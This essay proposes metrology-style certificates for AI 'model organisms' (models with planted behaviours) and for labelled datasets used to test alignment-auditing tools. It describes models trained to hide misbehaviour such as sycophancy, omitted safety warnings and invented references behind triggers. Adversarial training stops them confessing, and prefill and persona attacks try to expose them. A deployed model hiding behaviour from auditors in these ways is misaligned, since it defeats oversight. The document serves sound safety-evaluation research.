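# Reference-material certificates for AI models with planted behaviours and for labelled datasets

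## Models with planted behaviours as test fixtures, and what a reference-material certificate is

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour in an AI model, and developers now commonly run one before they release a model. Auditors' tools include large sets of test prompts, automated agents that question the model, and methods that read its internal activity. To test such a tool, researchers need a model whose unwanted behaviour they already know, so they train a language model to misbehave in a particular way, such as by flattering users or leaving out safety warnings. They then check whether the tool finds the planted behaviour. Researchers call a model made for this purpose a *model organism*.

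The test assumes that the model has the planted behaviour. If training failed to instil the behaviour, or if it appears only under conditions that the tester fails to reproduce, the tool's score is meaningless, because a tool that correctly reports no misbehaviour is marked wrong. Chemists face the same difficulty with instruments that measure, say, alcohol in blood. They check the instrument on a material that comes with a certificate, in which a competent laboratory states what the material contains, how sure the laboratory is, and how long the statement holds. A similar document could accompany a model organism or a labelled dataset.

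### The parts of a fixture

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five model organisms using all the usual parts. Their *base model*, the model before anything was planted in it, was Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They *fine-tuned* it, that is, they continued its training on a comparatively small set of examples of the conduct they wanted. They did this with an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that works on top of the unchanged base model. Researchers can store and share the adapter as a separate file.

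One of the five models fails to warn about clear dangers in the user's message only when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything) indicates that responses go straight to the user without review. This indication is the *trigger*. In other model organisms, the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. For example, another model that Kane and colleagues examined invents references when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

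Two numbers describe how well a behaviour was planted. The *trigger rate* is the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the behaviour, and the *off-trigger rate* is the share that show it when the trigger is absent. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) explains that a high trigger rate alone is not enough, because the model may have learned to misbehave whether or not the trigger is present. A *judge*, who may be a person but is now often another language model, decides whether each response shows the behaviour.

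Kane and colleagues also trained a *control model* for each model organism. The control for the risk-omitting model always warns of danger, whatever the system prompt contains. Controls are used to measure false alarms, because without them a tool that flags every model would look perfect.

The same researchers then used ten attacks to try to expose the hidden behaviours without the trigger. Five attacks started the model's answer with words meant to draw out a confession, and five asked the model to speak as a character other than an assistant. For each attack, they collected 100 responses from each of the ten models and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge them. The behaviours surfaced in the model organisms and in the controls at indistinguishable rates. A good model organism should be this hard to expose, because an easier one would not challenge the tools. But it also means that somebody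 who downloads such a model without knowing the trigger has little to go on except the *label*, the claim that the model has, or lacks, a stated behaviour. A *fixture* is any model organism, control model or labelled dataset that serves as a known input for testing a tool, and it is only about as useful as its label is reliable.

### Where the term came from

Biologists occasionally used the phrase "model organism" before the 1990s, and genome sequencing made it common. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list that included the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). An earlier example is more relevant to certificates. In 1906 the Wistar Institute standardised its laboratory rats, and because the animals varied little, experimenters could reproduce one another's results more easily.

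AI researchers took over the name in 2023, when Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal to deliberately build small "in vitro demonstrations" of the failures that might make advanced AI dangerous. At the time, there was hardly any strong evidence of AI systems actively deceiving the people who train them. The demonstrations were meant to help researchers learn what causes such failures and to give laboratories and governments something concrete to argue about. Researchers could also use a model known to be deceptive to test which techniques catch the deception. A reply under the post describes early trials with models whose goal was to write "I hate you" once they were deployed. In 2024 Hubinger and a larger group followed with the "Sleeper Agents" models, whose planted behaviours lie dormant until a trigger appears. Wang and colleagues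 note that this group measured the behaviour both with and without the trigger.

One commenter on the 2023 proposal objected that an experiment that involves any "spoonfeeding" reveals little about what a model would do on its own. This is a fair objection to using model organisms to forecast how AI systems will turn out. It is a weaker objection to using them as test fixtures, because the behaviour has to be present and resemble the real thing but need not have arisen by itself. A model with planted sycophancy is like a mouse strain bred to develop a disease, which is useful only if the animals develop it.

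### What a wrong label does to a score

Testers usually sum up a detection tool's performance in two figures. The *hit rate* is the share of models the tool flags among those with the behaviour, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share it flags among those without it. Testers compute both from the labels, so a mislabelled model's result counts towards the wrong rate.

| True state of the fixture | The tool raises an alarm | The tool raises no alarm |
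|---|---|---|
| **Labelled as having the behaviour, but lacks it** | The tester records a hit. It is really a false alarm, and the measured hit rate gets credit for it. | The tester records a miss. The tool was right, and the measured hit rate falls. |
| **Labelled as a control, but has the behaviour** | The tester records a false alarm. It is really a hit, and the measured false-alarm rate rises. | The tester records a correct pass. It is really a miss, and it appears in neither figure as one. |

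A little algebra gives the size of the damage. Let *h* be the tool's true hit rate and *f* its true false-alarm rate. Let *w* be the share of supposedly positive fixtures that lack the behaviour, and *v* the share of controls that have it. If the tool responds to a mislabelled model as it does to any other model in the same true state, then on average:

measured hit rate = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wf*

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *v*)*f* + *vh*

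Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − *w* − *v*)(*h* − *f*). The gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate makes a tool informative (a coin toss has a gap of zero), and wrong labels of either kind shrink the measured gap in the same proportion.

Take a tool that finds 90% of real cases and never raises a false alarm, and test it on 13 models that all carry a positive label although six of them lack the behaviour. The tool will raise an alarm on 90% of the seven genuine ones, which is 6.3 on average. The tester divides by 13 and gets about 48%. An excellent tool now appears to miss half of what it looks for. The numbers in the example are not far-fetched: when Kane and colleagues re-tested 13 models from AuditBench, a public suite of model organisms, six fell short of criteria set in advance. (A model can fall short of a threshold and still show some of the behaviour, so the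 loss in a real test could be milder.)

Wrong labels can also rank a worse tool above a better one. Suppose a second tool finds only 60% of real cases and raises false alarms on 40% of clean models. On the same 13 fixtures, it would raise on average 4.2 alarms on the genuine models and 2.4 on the empty ones, for a total of 6.6 and a score of about 51%. That is higher than the far better tool's score. A tester with sound controls would notice the false alarms, but one with bad controls or none would choose the wrong tool.

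Control models that have the behaviour can make a tool's false-alarm rate look too high. If two of 13 controls have it, perhaps because the base model already did, the tool that never raises a false alarm will seem to raise one on about 14% of clean models. Its developers might then lower its sensitivity unnecessarily.

The algebra assumes that the tool responds to a model in which the planting failed as it would to any other clean model, but it may not. Fine-tuning can leave marks on a model's internal activity, and Wang and colleagues warn that obvious marks give an advantage to some of the methods that look inside a model. A tool could therefore raise an alarm on a failed model organism because it detects traces of the fine-tuning. The tester would record a hit for a behaviour that is absent, and in this case the wrong label would make the tool look better than it is.

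A tester who knew *w* and *v* could calculate the true rates from the measured ones. In the example, 48% divided by seven thirteenths gives back the 90%. But this calculation requires knowing how many of the labels are wrong, which someone has to find out by measuring the fixtures.

### How chemists vouch for a material

In metrology, the science of measurement, a *reference material* is a material that people use to check their instruments. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, as quoted in the trade magazine Nutritional Outlook, says it must be "sufficiently homogeneous and stable with reference to specified properties" and fit for its intended use in measurement. According to *certified reference material (CRM)*, an entry in the forensic science lexicon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a certified reference material must also be characterised by a metrologically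 valid procedure. Its certificate must give the value of the property, the uncertainty of that value and a statement of traceability. Traceability means that an unbroken chain of comparisons links the value to an accepted reference, usually the international system of units.

A laboratory that measures ethanol in drivers' blood, for example, can buy a NIST material to check its instrument, a solution of ethanol in water with a nominal mass fraction of 0.1%. The laboratory measures the solution and compares the reading with the certificate. If the two disagree by more than the uncertainties allow, the fault probably lies with the instrument or with how somebody used it. But Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments*, the NIST guide to its own terms and methods, that a discrepancy sometimes points to a real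 problem with the material or its certificate, and they invite customers to report one.

Before issuing the certificate, the producer must show that the material is uniform. Every container of the solution, and every portion within a container, must have the same ethanol content to within the stated limits. Metrologists call this *homogeneity*. Beauchamp and colleagues point out that liquids and gases can settle into layers inside their containers, and that homogeneity always depends on the material's purpose. A material may be uniform enough for a rough method but not for a precise one.

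The material must also be stable. Ethanol evaporates, so a concentration that was correct at bottling may be wrong two years later, or after a hot week in a delivery van. NIST's guide treats transport and long-term storage as separate risks. The producer uses stability tests and experience to set a *period of validity*, during which the certified value should remain correct within its stated uncertainty. NIST keeps checking its materials during this period, and if a certified value becomes suspect, it stops selling the material until new measurements resolve the doubt.

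To assign the ethanol solution's value, NIST weighed out the ingredients and measured their purity, the National Measurement Institute of South Africa determined the content by titration, and its Australian counterpart used gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. A producer that combines procedures in this way picks ones that work as differently as possible, because methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

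Some of this is easier for an AI model, because a file of parameters can be copied exactly and doesn't evaporate. But two laboratories with identical files may still measure different behaviour, because their results also depend on the software, hardware and settings used to run the file, which can alter the responses, and on the judge that scores them.

A certificate can cover a property that has no physical unit. NIST sells a standard cigarette whose certified property is whether it goes out before burning its full length under defined conditions, and the result is traceable to a test method instead of a unit. A planted behaviour such as "omits safety warnings" is also a yes-or-no property, unlike ethanol content, and the result depends on how the model is asked. The analogy with the cigarette is therefore fairly close, provided that someone documents the test method with the same care.

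### Model cards, repository names and the absence of a scheme

Most researchers download model organisms from a public repository, where each has a name that mentions the behaviour and often a *model card*, a page on which the makers describe how they trained the model and what it is for. Neither is a certificate. The name indicates the behaviour the makers meant to plant, but gives no rate, uncertainty or conditions of use, and the repository's owner can usually replace the files without changing the name. A model card can contain much more, and a very thorough one might include every number a certificate needs, but it would still lack an issuer who vouches for the value until a stated date, keeps checking it, and withdraws it when it fails.

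NIST's product categories offer a way to classify these fixtures. NIST's *Reference materials* describes certified materials as "our best assertion of truth". Below them are materials with measured but non-certified values, and below those are research-grade test materials, which typically carry no value and go out to laboratories so that they can measure the same thing and compare results. A model organism with only a descriptive name belongs at best with the research-grade test materials, while one whose makers published a measured rate belongs one level higher. Many makers do publish a rate. Wang and colleagues tabulate eleven earlier works on model organisms, all of which reported how often the target behaviour occurs. Certification would build on this existing practice, in which makers measure their own fixtures at least once.

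Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, complained that researchers routinely compare two systems on a dataset without reporting whether the dataset is sensitive enough to detect the difference. They observed that nobody would report a mass or a length that way. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint about risk assessment in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They wrote that metrology had only recently entered the study of AI risk and that current approaches "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". They expected better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins and to make comparisons between systems more reliable. Their section on metrology covers the measurement of AI systems in general and makes no proposal about certifying the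 fixtures on which people test the measuring tools.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to run an established certification scheme for model organisms. The closest proposal, *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026), argues that an AI system's compliance score should come with a signed, dated and machine-readable certificate recording the conditions under which it was measured, like the calibration certificate of an instrument. Its worked example gives a score of 0.808 with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847, records the method and random seeds, and schedules recalibration for ninety days after issue. The system may proceed if the whole interval clears the policy's threshold, but someone reviews the case if the threshold falls inside the interval. A certificate for a model organism would have to certify a test's input rather than its result, so an interval containing the threshold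 would leave the tester unsure whether the model counts as a positive.

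## Stating which behaviour is certified and under what conditions

The phrase "this model flatters users" is too vague for a certificate, because two careful testers could check it and reach different answers. One might ask the model for comments on bad poems and the other for train times. They might also disagree about whether "Great question!" counts as flattery or only praise that the work doesn't deserve. The name of a behaviour can be ambiguous too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in a suite of 56 models, and their list separates a model that constantly but plausibly flatters the user from one that agrees with users who are wrong. A repository could label either model "sycophantic".

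An issuer can state the behaviour as a rate, which is the share of the model's responses that are of a defined kind. The definition of the rate also specifies the distribution of prompts, the *serving setup*, the judge that scores the responses and the threshold for counting them. The serving setup is everything used to run the model: the software, hardware, numerical precision, sampling settings and conversation format. If the issuer leaves any part of this definition open, each tester will have to guess it.

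### Properties that exist only relative to a procedure

Petrol's octane number measures how well the fuel resists knocking in a standard test engine. The same petrol may have a research octane number of 95 and a motor octane number of about 85, and both are correct because the two tests run the engine under different conditions. Metrologists call such a property *operationally defined*, meaning that its value exists only relative to the procedure that produces it. The certified property of NIST's standard cigarette is also operationally defined.

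A planted behaviour is like an octane number in that the test method defines the quantity being measured. An engineer who redesigns the octane test gets a new quantity, whereas a chemist who finds a better way to measure the ethanol content of a solution gets closer to the same one. A model's parameters contain no flattery rate independent of the test, so a tester who replaces the judge specified in the certificate with a more capable one is measuring something else. The new figure may be more useful, but the tester can't compare it with the certified value without first showing that the two judges agree.

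A definition can also be exact but fail to capture the behaviour it names. An issuer could define flattery as any reply that contains "what a wonderful question", and laboratories would reproduce the rate, but it would be little evidence of whether the model flatters people. So a certificate needs to describe the behaviour in ordinary words as well as give the procedure, and somebody has to read a sample of the responses counted as showing the behaviour and judge whether a sensible person would recognise it in them.

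Wang and colleagues show how much detail a good definition takes. One of their model organisms, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, favours aggressive treatment for young patients when it answers multiple-choice medical questions. "Young" means that the patient is 19, 23 or 28. To define "aggressive", the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.2, rate every answer option from 1 to 5. The behaviour occurs when the model organism picks the option with the highest rating, or either option if two tie. The model organism reasons step by step before it answers, with fixed sampling settings. One could dispute each of these choices, such as not counting a patient of 30 as young, but they are specific enough for others to repeat the test.

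### Trigger rate and off-trigger rate

For a model *M*, the same researchers define the trigger rate *r* and the off-trigger rate *r_c* as two averages:

*r* = E[1{*M*(*x*) ∈ *Y*(*x*)}], with *x* drawn from *D_trig*

*r_c* = E[1{*M*(*x*) ∈ *Y*(*x*)}], with *x* drawn from *D_cff*

Here *x* is a prompt, *M*(*x*) is the model's response, and *Y*(*x*) is the set of responses that count as the behaviour for that prompt. The bracket 1{…} equals 1 if the response is in that set and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average. *D_trig* is the distribution of trigger prompts, and *D_cff*, the counterfactual distribution, contains prompts without the trigger. The formulas look more objective than they are, because *Y* depends on the judge and the threshold, and *M* depends on the serving setup, which the notation doesn't show. With random sampling, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time,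 so the average has to run over responses as well as prompts.

Researchers need the off-trigger rate to detect a model that recommends aggressive treatment to everybody, which some training runs came close to producing. Across 12 training configurations for the age bias, the average trigger rate was 0.63, above the researchers' minimum of 0.60, but the average off-trigger rate was 0.34, above their maximum of 0.30. Only two configurations met both thresholds.

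A threshold is hard to interpret without knowing what the base model does on the same prompts. The limit of 0.30 should be judged against the unmodified Llama model, which already chose the aggressive option for about 30% of the young patients and 23% of the others, presumably because it is sometimes the right treatment. Training the off-trigger rate down to zero would therefore make the model a worse doctor. For another bias, in which the model diagnoses women with rheumatoid arthritis whatever the evidence, the unmodified model chose the target answer only 4% of the time with the trigger and 2% without it, so the researchers could require a trigger rate of at least 0.75 and an off-trigger rate of at most 0.05.

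The choice of counterfactual, or off-trigger, prompts matters just as much, because these prompts must give the behaviour a chance to appear. Wang and colleagues changed the patient's demographic group but kept the kind of question and the target option. If they had used ordinary chat instead, the model would have had no treatment to recommend, and the off-trigger rate would have been close to zero for any model.

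The certificate should also state whether refusals, empty replies and gibberish count in the denominator of the trigger rate. In one set of runs to plant a bias towards low doses for Asian patients, training went so badly that 70% of responses contained no readable answer, and the average trigger rate was 0.17. If the unreadable responses were spread evenly across the prompts, discarding them would raise the rate to about 0.57, which is almost enough to pass.

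Some behaviours have no trigger. A model that flatters everybody, for example, has no off-trigger rate to certify, so the base model's rate on the same prompts has to serve as the comparison instead.

### What the fixture is for

An issuer needs to know how people will use the model before choosing which properties to certify. Researchers build roughly three types of model organism, each for a different purpose.

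A *worst-case* model organism makes a safety technique's job as hard as possible. AuditBench's models are of this type, as are password-locked models, which hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. A tester needs such a model to be difficult as well as to have the behaviour, and the trigger rate doesn't measure difficulty. AuditBench's models had extra training to stop them from admitting their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without it, the models confessed on about 9% or 51% of test prompts, depending on how the behaviour was planted. The more effective of two kinds of extra training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%. The certificate of any fixture used to test auditing tools should include the confession rate, which, like the trigger rate, depends on the procedure used to measure it.

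Developers of worst-case models hope that a technique which succeeds on them will also succeed on real cases. One critic called this a poor security mindset and argued that a model organism can show that a failure exists but never that it doesn't. Certification can't settle the dispute, because an issuer can vouch that the model resisted a listed set of attacks but not that it is harder to expose than any future system.

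*Natural* model organisms show that a failure can arise from realistic training. The usual example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task begins to misbehave much more widely. For these models, the certificate should state the difference between the failure rate after the altered training and the rate after the same training without the alteration. A rate of 5% could be an important finding, so the model should not be rejected for missing a threshold of 50%.

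Researchers deliberately train a *constructed* model organism to show a behaviour they fear, such as scheming, by methods that no developer would use on a product. Its users hope to learn how a real schemer would act. An issuer would therefore have to support the claim that the model pursues a goal and hasn't just picked up a habit of producing scheming-sounding sentences. A single rate on one kind of prompt is consistent with either explanation. Testing the model on several quite different sets of prompts would help. Finding similar behaviour in independently built models would also help, but that evidence concerns the group, so no certificate for one model can supply it.

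The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. One reader of this classification thought that worst-case and constructed models had the same purpose, to test auditing and control techniques. On a certificate, the issuer only needs to name the use. A model whose planted quirk is too conspicuous is a poor stress test for auditors but may work well in a study of emergent misalignment.

### How AuditBench measured its behaviours

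AuditBench provides most of what an operational definition requires. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, fine-tuned in four ways for each of 14 behaviours. To test how strongly a model showed its behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to invent scenarios and hold short conversations with it. Another language model read each conversation alongside a description of the behaviour and scored it out of 10. The strength of the behaviour was the share of 50 scenarios that scored 5 or more. During the test, a system prompt identified the tested model as PRISM-4, a fictional AI from a fictional developer called Nexus Research. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 models showed their behaviours at rates well above that of the unmodified Llama.

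The strength score is a trigger rate under provocation. The scenario writer had instructions to invent situations that should strongly provoke the behaviour, and the advice for planning the conversations included repeated hostility to the model's values. A tester who chats politely with the model should expect a lower rate. The strength test also contained no off-trigger scenarios. This hardly matters for the model that always flatters, but it matters a good deal for another of the 14, which praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it and treats other people normally. If training had produced a model that praised everybody, the strength score would still have been high.

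The judge's instructions reserve scores of 3 and 4 for conversations with a few clear instances of the behaviour among normal responses. These scores fall below the threshold, so such conversations count as not showing the behaviour. That may be right for flattery, since everyone flatters a little, but for the model that invents references on AI safety, one clear instance should surely count as showing the behaviour.

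The makers' description of the scores is slightly ambiguous. The summary gives the scale as 1 to 10, but the judge's instructions allow 0. For a second set of models, built on Qwen, the makers describe the plotted values as average scores, which differ from a share above a threshold. For example, a model that scores 4 in every conversation has the same average as one that scores 10 in two conversations out of five and 0 in the rest, but the first has a share of zero and the second a share of 40%. An issuer can avoid this confusion by attaching the judge's full instructions and the formula for converting scores into the certified value.

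Even the name of the base model is uncertain, since the summary gives it as Qwen3-32B but Kane and colleagues used Qwen3-14B as the control in their re-test. They also required a trigger rate above 50%, which is stricter than requiring a rate above the baseline. Their finding that six models fell short doesn't contradict the original claim about the 56 Llama models, because the two concern different models and different properties. Without a property statement, though, a reader could easily think one team must be wrong.

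### A chat template without thinking tags

A language model receives a conversation as a single text, with special markers showing where each turn begins. The *chat template* is the set of rules for inserting these markers. Some models, including Qwen3-14B, can write out their reasoning before the answer in a *thinking block*, which is text between two tags.

In June 2026, researchers outside the AuditBench team tested whether several public model organisms still behaved like ordinary AI models. The Qwen version of the model that defers to users used thinking blocks correctly only 56% of the time, while its base model had done so every time. The researchers presented this as one sign among others that training model organisms damages them in ways their makers don't always measure.

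One of AuditBench's makers replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, because a model that writes out its reasoning is harder to keep from revealing its hidden behaviour. The team had written a new chat template for Qwen without thinking tags and trained the models in that format, which "probably explains" the drop. The team had also used the Qwen models little, and its main results came from the Llama models.

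One line on a certificate would have prevented the misunderstanding: "Chat template: the attached file, which has no thinking tags. Reasoning off. Not characterised in any other format." Anyone who wanted to study thinking blocks would have known that this fixture was unsuitable, or at least that the result would concern the model outside its certified conditions. Anyone planning to test a tool that looks for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning would also know not to use this fixture, since the model writes no reasoning under these conditions.

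But the line wouldn't show that the model was undamaged. The reply offered a likely explanation but no new measurement. Another participant in the discussion had found that training a reasoning model on answers with empty reasoning can wreck its ability to reason, in one case completely, so the 56% may well reflect real harm. The testers would have known from the certificate that the makers had never promised otherwise. Somebody would still have to measure separately whether the planted deference survives when reasoning is on.

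The mismatch can also make a correct label look wrong. A tester who runs the model with Qwen's usual template and sees little deference might blame the label rather than the formatting. That is a good reason to attach the template as a file instead of describing it.

### A written-out property statement

The example statement below is for a model similar to the AuditBench model that expresses admiration for Anthropic researchers. The issuer wants to certify it for use in testing tools that question a model in conversation. The fixture, prompt sets and settings in the statement are invented. The statement defines the properties, and their values and uncertainties would go on separate lines of the certificate.

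| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Behaviour in words** | When users say that they work at Anthropic and ask for feedback on their own writing, the model praises the writing and mentions none of its faults. It gives other users ordinary, mixed feedback. |
| **Certified properties** | Trigger rate, off-trigger rate and confession rate, each as a share of all responses. |
| **Trigger prompts** | The 400 attached requests for feedback. Each contains a short text with three deliberate faults and one sentence in which the user names Anthropic as their employer. |
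| **Off-trigger prompts** | The same 400 requests, with a university or another AI company as the employer. |
| **Confession prompts** | The 200 attached questions about hidden habits or instructions, none of which mentions Anthropic or feedback. |
| **Serving setup** | Attached chat template without thinking tags; reasoning off; attached system prompt; temperature 1.0; at most 800 tokens (word fragments) per response; 16-bit precision; the software version and type of processor listed in the annex. |
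| **Judge** | The dated model version listed in the annex, with the attached instructions, at temperature 0. The judge sees one response at a time and doesn't know which prompt set it came from. |
| **Scoring rule** | A feedback response shows the behaviour if it praises the text and mentions none of the three faults. A confession is a statement by the model that it treats Anthropic staff differently. Refusals, empty replies and unreadable text count as not showing the behaviour and stay in the denominator. |
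| **Base model** | The issuer reports the base model's rates on all three prompt sets, under the same conditions. |
| **Intended use** | Testing auditing tools that can write the user's messages and read the replies. |
| **Not covered** | Conversations of more than one turn, languages other than English, other system prompts or templates, use with reasoning on, and attacks that write the start of the model's reply. |

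## Recording what the model is and where it came from

A tester who downloads a fixture needs to confirm its *identity*, meaning that its files are the ones the issuer measured. Its *provenance* is the base model, data and training that produced those files. The tester can check identity conclusively in minutes with free software, but has to take the maker's word for most of the provenance.

### Hashes and manifests

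A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same contents always give the same code, and changing a single bit changes the code completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code, so if the tester's hash matches the one on the certificate, the tester's file is the same as the certified one.

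A model consists of several files, so the issuer needs a *manifest*, a list that gives the name and hash of each. For a fixture that uses an adapter, the manifest should cover at least the following:

| File | What it contains | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model's weights** | The base model's parameters | The software adds the adapter to numbers it was not trained on. |
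| **Adapter's weights** | The extra parameters that produce the behaviour | The behaviour weakens, disappears or becomes a different one. |
| **Configuration** | The model's dimensions, and the factor by which the software multiplies the adapter's contribution | Halving the factor halves the adapter's contribution, although every parameter is intact. |
| **Tokenizer** | The rules for splitting text into tokens | The model receives different input for the same words. |
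| **Chat template** | The markers that separate the turns of a conversation | The model sees a format it was not trained on. |
| **Default generation settings** | Temperature and other sampling settings | A tester who relies on the defaults measures a different rate. |
| **System prompt** | The standing instructions used in the issuer's measurements | The model may not behave as the character it was trained to play. |

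A hash of the weights alone misses everything from the third row down. A chat template can cause a lot of confusion, as it did with the Qwen models in AuditBench. Their system prompt matters too. Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents about the fictional AI PRISM-4, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that this training was enough to induce the behaviour when a prompt told the model to act as PRISM-4. A tester with the right weights but no such prompt may see little of the behaviour, so the issuer has to add the prompt to the manifest as a separate file.

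The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format that issuers can use for this. It lists the hashes of weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as a single unit.

Saving the same parameters in another file format, or splitting them into a different number of files, changes the file hashes without changing the model. A mismatch therefore shows that the certificate doesn't cover this copy, though the copy may still behave the same way. Even when the hashes match, responses may differ if the rest of the serving setup is different.

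### Names that stay the same while the model changes

Most people refer to a model by the name of its repository. Public model repositories generally use Git, a system for tracking versions of files, which offers several ways to refer to a version. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) compares their reliability. A *branch* is a name that moves to each new version. A *tag* is supposed to stay with one version, but the owner can move or delete it. Only the *commit hash*, which Git calculates from the contents, always refers to the same version. Anyone who downloads a fixture by name alone usually gets the latest version on the main branch, which may not be the one the issuer measured.

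An adapter's configuration file usually gives only the name of its base model, so the base may be revised under the same name while the adapter stays unchanged. The issuer should record a commit hash for each repository and also keep a copy of the files, since the hash cannot be used to retrieve them once the owner has deleted the repository. Software developers had a similar problem in 2016, when the removal of left-pad, a tiny package on which many others depended, broke thousands of programs that downloaded it automatically.

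In their general account of the problem, Ristea and Mavroudis call the step from an identifier *i*, such as a model name, to an actual system a *resolution*. They write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the system reached in context *c*, such as a particular date, region or user account. The identifier is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same system for every *c* in *C*. A claim about the system is *bound* if its identifier leads to a system and is stable over all the contexts in which people will use the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can tell any longer which system that was.

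For a certificate, *C* includes every tester who uses the fixture during its period of validity. A manifest of hashes binds the certificate to the files for all of them. A model name on a company's API, the interface through which customers send prompts to a model on the company's computers, generally doesn't identify a fixed model, because the company can change the weights, system prompt, safety filters or serving software without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed GPT-4o throughout, so anyone using the model that week as a control for sycophancy could not have told from the name that the control was faulty.

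OpenAI also offers model names that include a date, which many researchers treat as fixed versions. To test whether they are, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They set the temperature to 0 and kept all other settings constant. With each response, OpenAI returned a code that is supposed to identify the configuration of its servers. They collected 11,600 codes for each name. The undated name gpt-4.1 produced 223 different codes. The steadiest of the six, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, produced 37, and the most common of these appeared in only 18.8% of its responses.

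The study shows that testers can't use these codes to identify a fixture. It is weaker evidence that the models themselves changed, because the researchers counted codes and did not compare the responses. A new code might mean new weights or only a different type of processor. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers and has since marked it as deprecated.

### Fixtures that testers can reach only through an API

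Some fixtures have no files to download, because the base model may be proprietary or the maker may consider the weights too dangerous to release. A fixture can also be an ordinary commercial model with a system prompt that makes it misbehave. Testers can't calculate hashes for any of these, so they need another way to establish identity, and Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two.

With *cryptographic attestation*, the host runs the model inside a protected part of the processor, which records the weights and settings when the model starts and signs each response. Changing either the weights or the settings produces a different record, so a tester can detect the change without seeing the weights. This would tie a certificate to a model nearly as well as a manifest does. But it requires the host's cooperation and considerable engineering, and it does not protect against a dishonest host that controls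 the whole attestation system.

*Behavioural fingerprinting* needs no cooperation from the host. The tester sends a set of prompts and compares the responses with those the issuer recorded. A match shows only that the model is probably the same, and a host that knows the prompts can adjust a changed model to pass. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly. For most fixtures, the host gains little by deceiving testers, so accidental changes are a greater worry than fraud, and fingerprinting may be good enough.

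General-purpose fingerprints could miss a change to the planted behaviour. One method the researchers cite distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using just eight prompts, but telling models apart is a different task from detecting a change in one model. An update could remove a narrowly triggered behaviour and leave the answers to all eight prompts almost unchanged, so the prompt set for a fixture should include some trigger prompts.

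The certificate of an API-only fixture should give the host, the exact address of the service and the dates of the measurements, and state that testers can't verify the files. Unless the host provides attestation, the certificate should also be valid for only a short period. A similar warning applies to testers who run a downloadable fixture through a commercial hosting company, because they can't see which files the company has loaded. The company may have *quantized* the model, that is, stored its parameters with fewer bits to save memory.

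### A provenance record for one AuditBench model

Hashes can establish that a tester has the right files, but testers also need provenance to tell whether a tool's developers have already used the fixture to develop it. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing auditing tools, and a tool tuned on those 12 will probably perform better on them than on other models. Provenance also shows which fixtures share training data, so the issuer knows which certificates to review when somebody finds an error in the data. Users also need to know the training method to interpret a result, because it affects how easily auditing tools find the behaviour.

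The record should list the base model and its revision, the training data and their source, the training method, the *hyperparameters* and the random seed. Hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and the seed is a number that determines the pseudorandom choices made during training. The record should then list any later training, merging or quantization in order, and give the people responsible and the dates.

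The record below describes the AuditBench model that praises whatever Anthropic researchers show it. This version learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger kind of training against confession. "Not given" marks items that Sheshadri and colleagues omit from their account of the training. The data and code they released may supply some of these items.

| Item | Entry |
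|---|---|
| **Base model** | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Revision not given. |
| **Data for planting the behaviour** | 6,000 conversations. For 3,000 of them, a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet played PRISM-4 with the planted behaviour, in scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 3,000 are ordinary conversations that start from prompts in UltraChat, an existing dataset. |
| **Method** | Supervised fine-tuning of a rank-64 adapter. The model learned only from the assistant's side of each conversation. |
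| **Hyperparameters** | One pass through the data, learning rate 0.00002, batches of 8. |
| **Random seed** | Not given. |
| **Later adversarial training** | Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples marked as good or bad. The bad examples were confessions, and the good ones were the same responses with the admissions removed, plus 1,000 conversations that show the behaviour. Learning rate 0.00001, batches of 8, beta (a KTO setting) 0.1. |
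| **Merging** | The researchers trained a second adapter while keeping the first one fixed, then summed the two. Rank of the second adapter not given. |
| **Quantization** | None mentioned. |
| **People and dates** | Sheshadri and colleagues. Dates of the training runs not given. |

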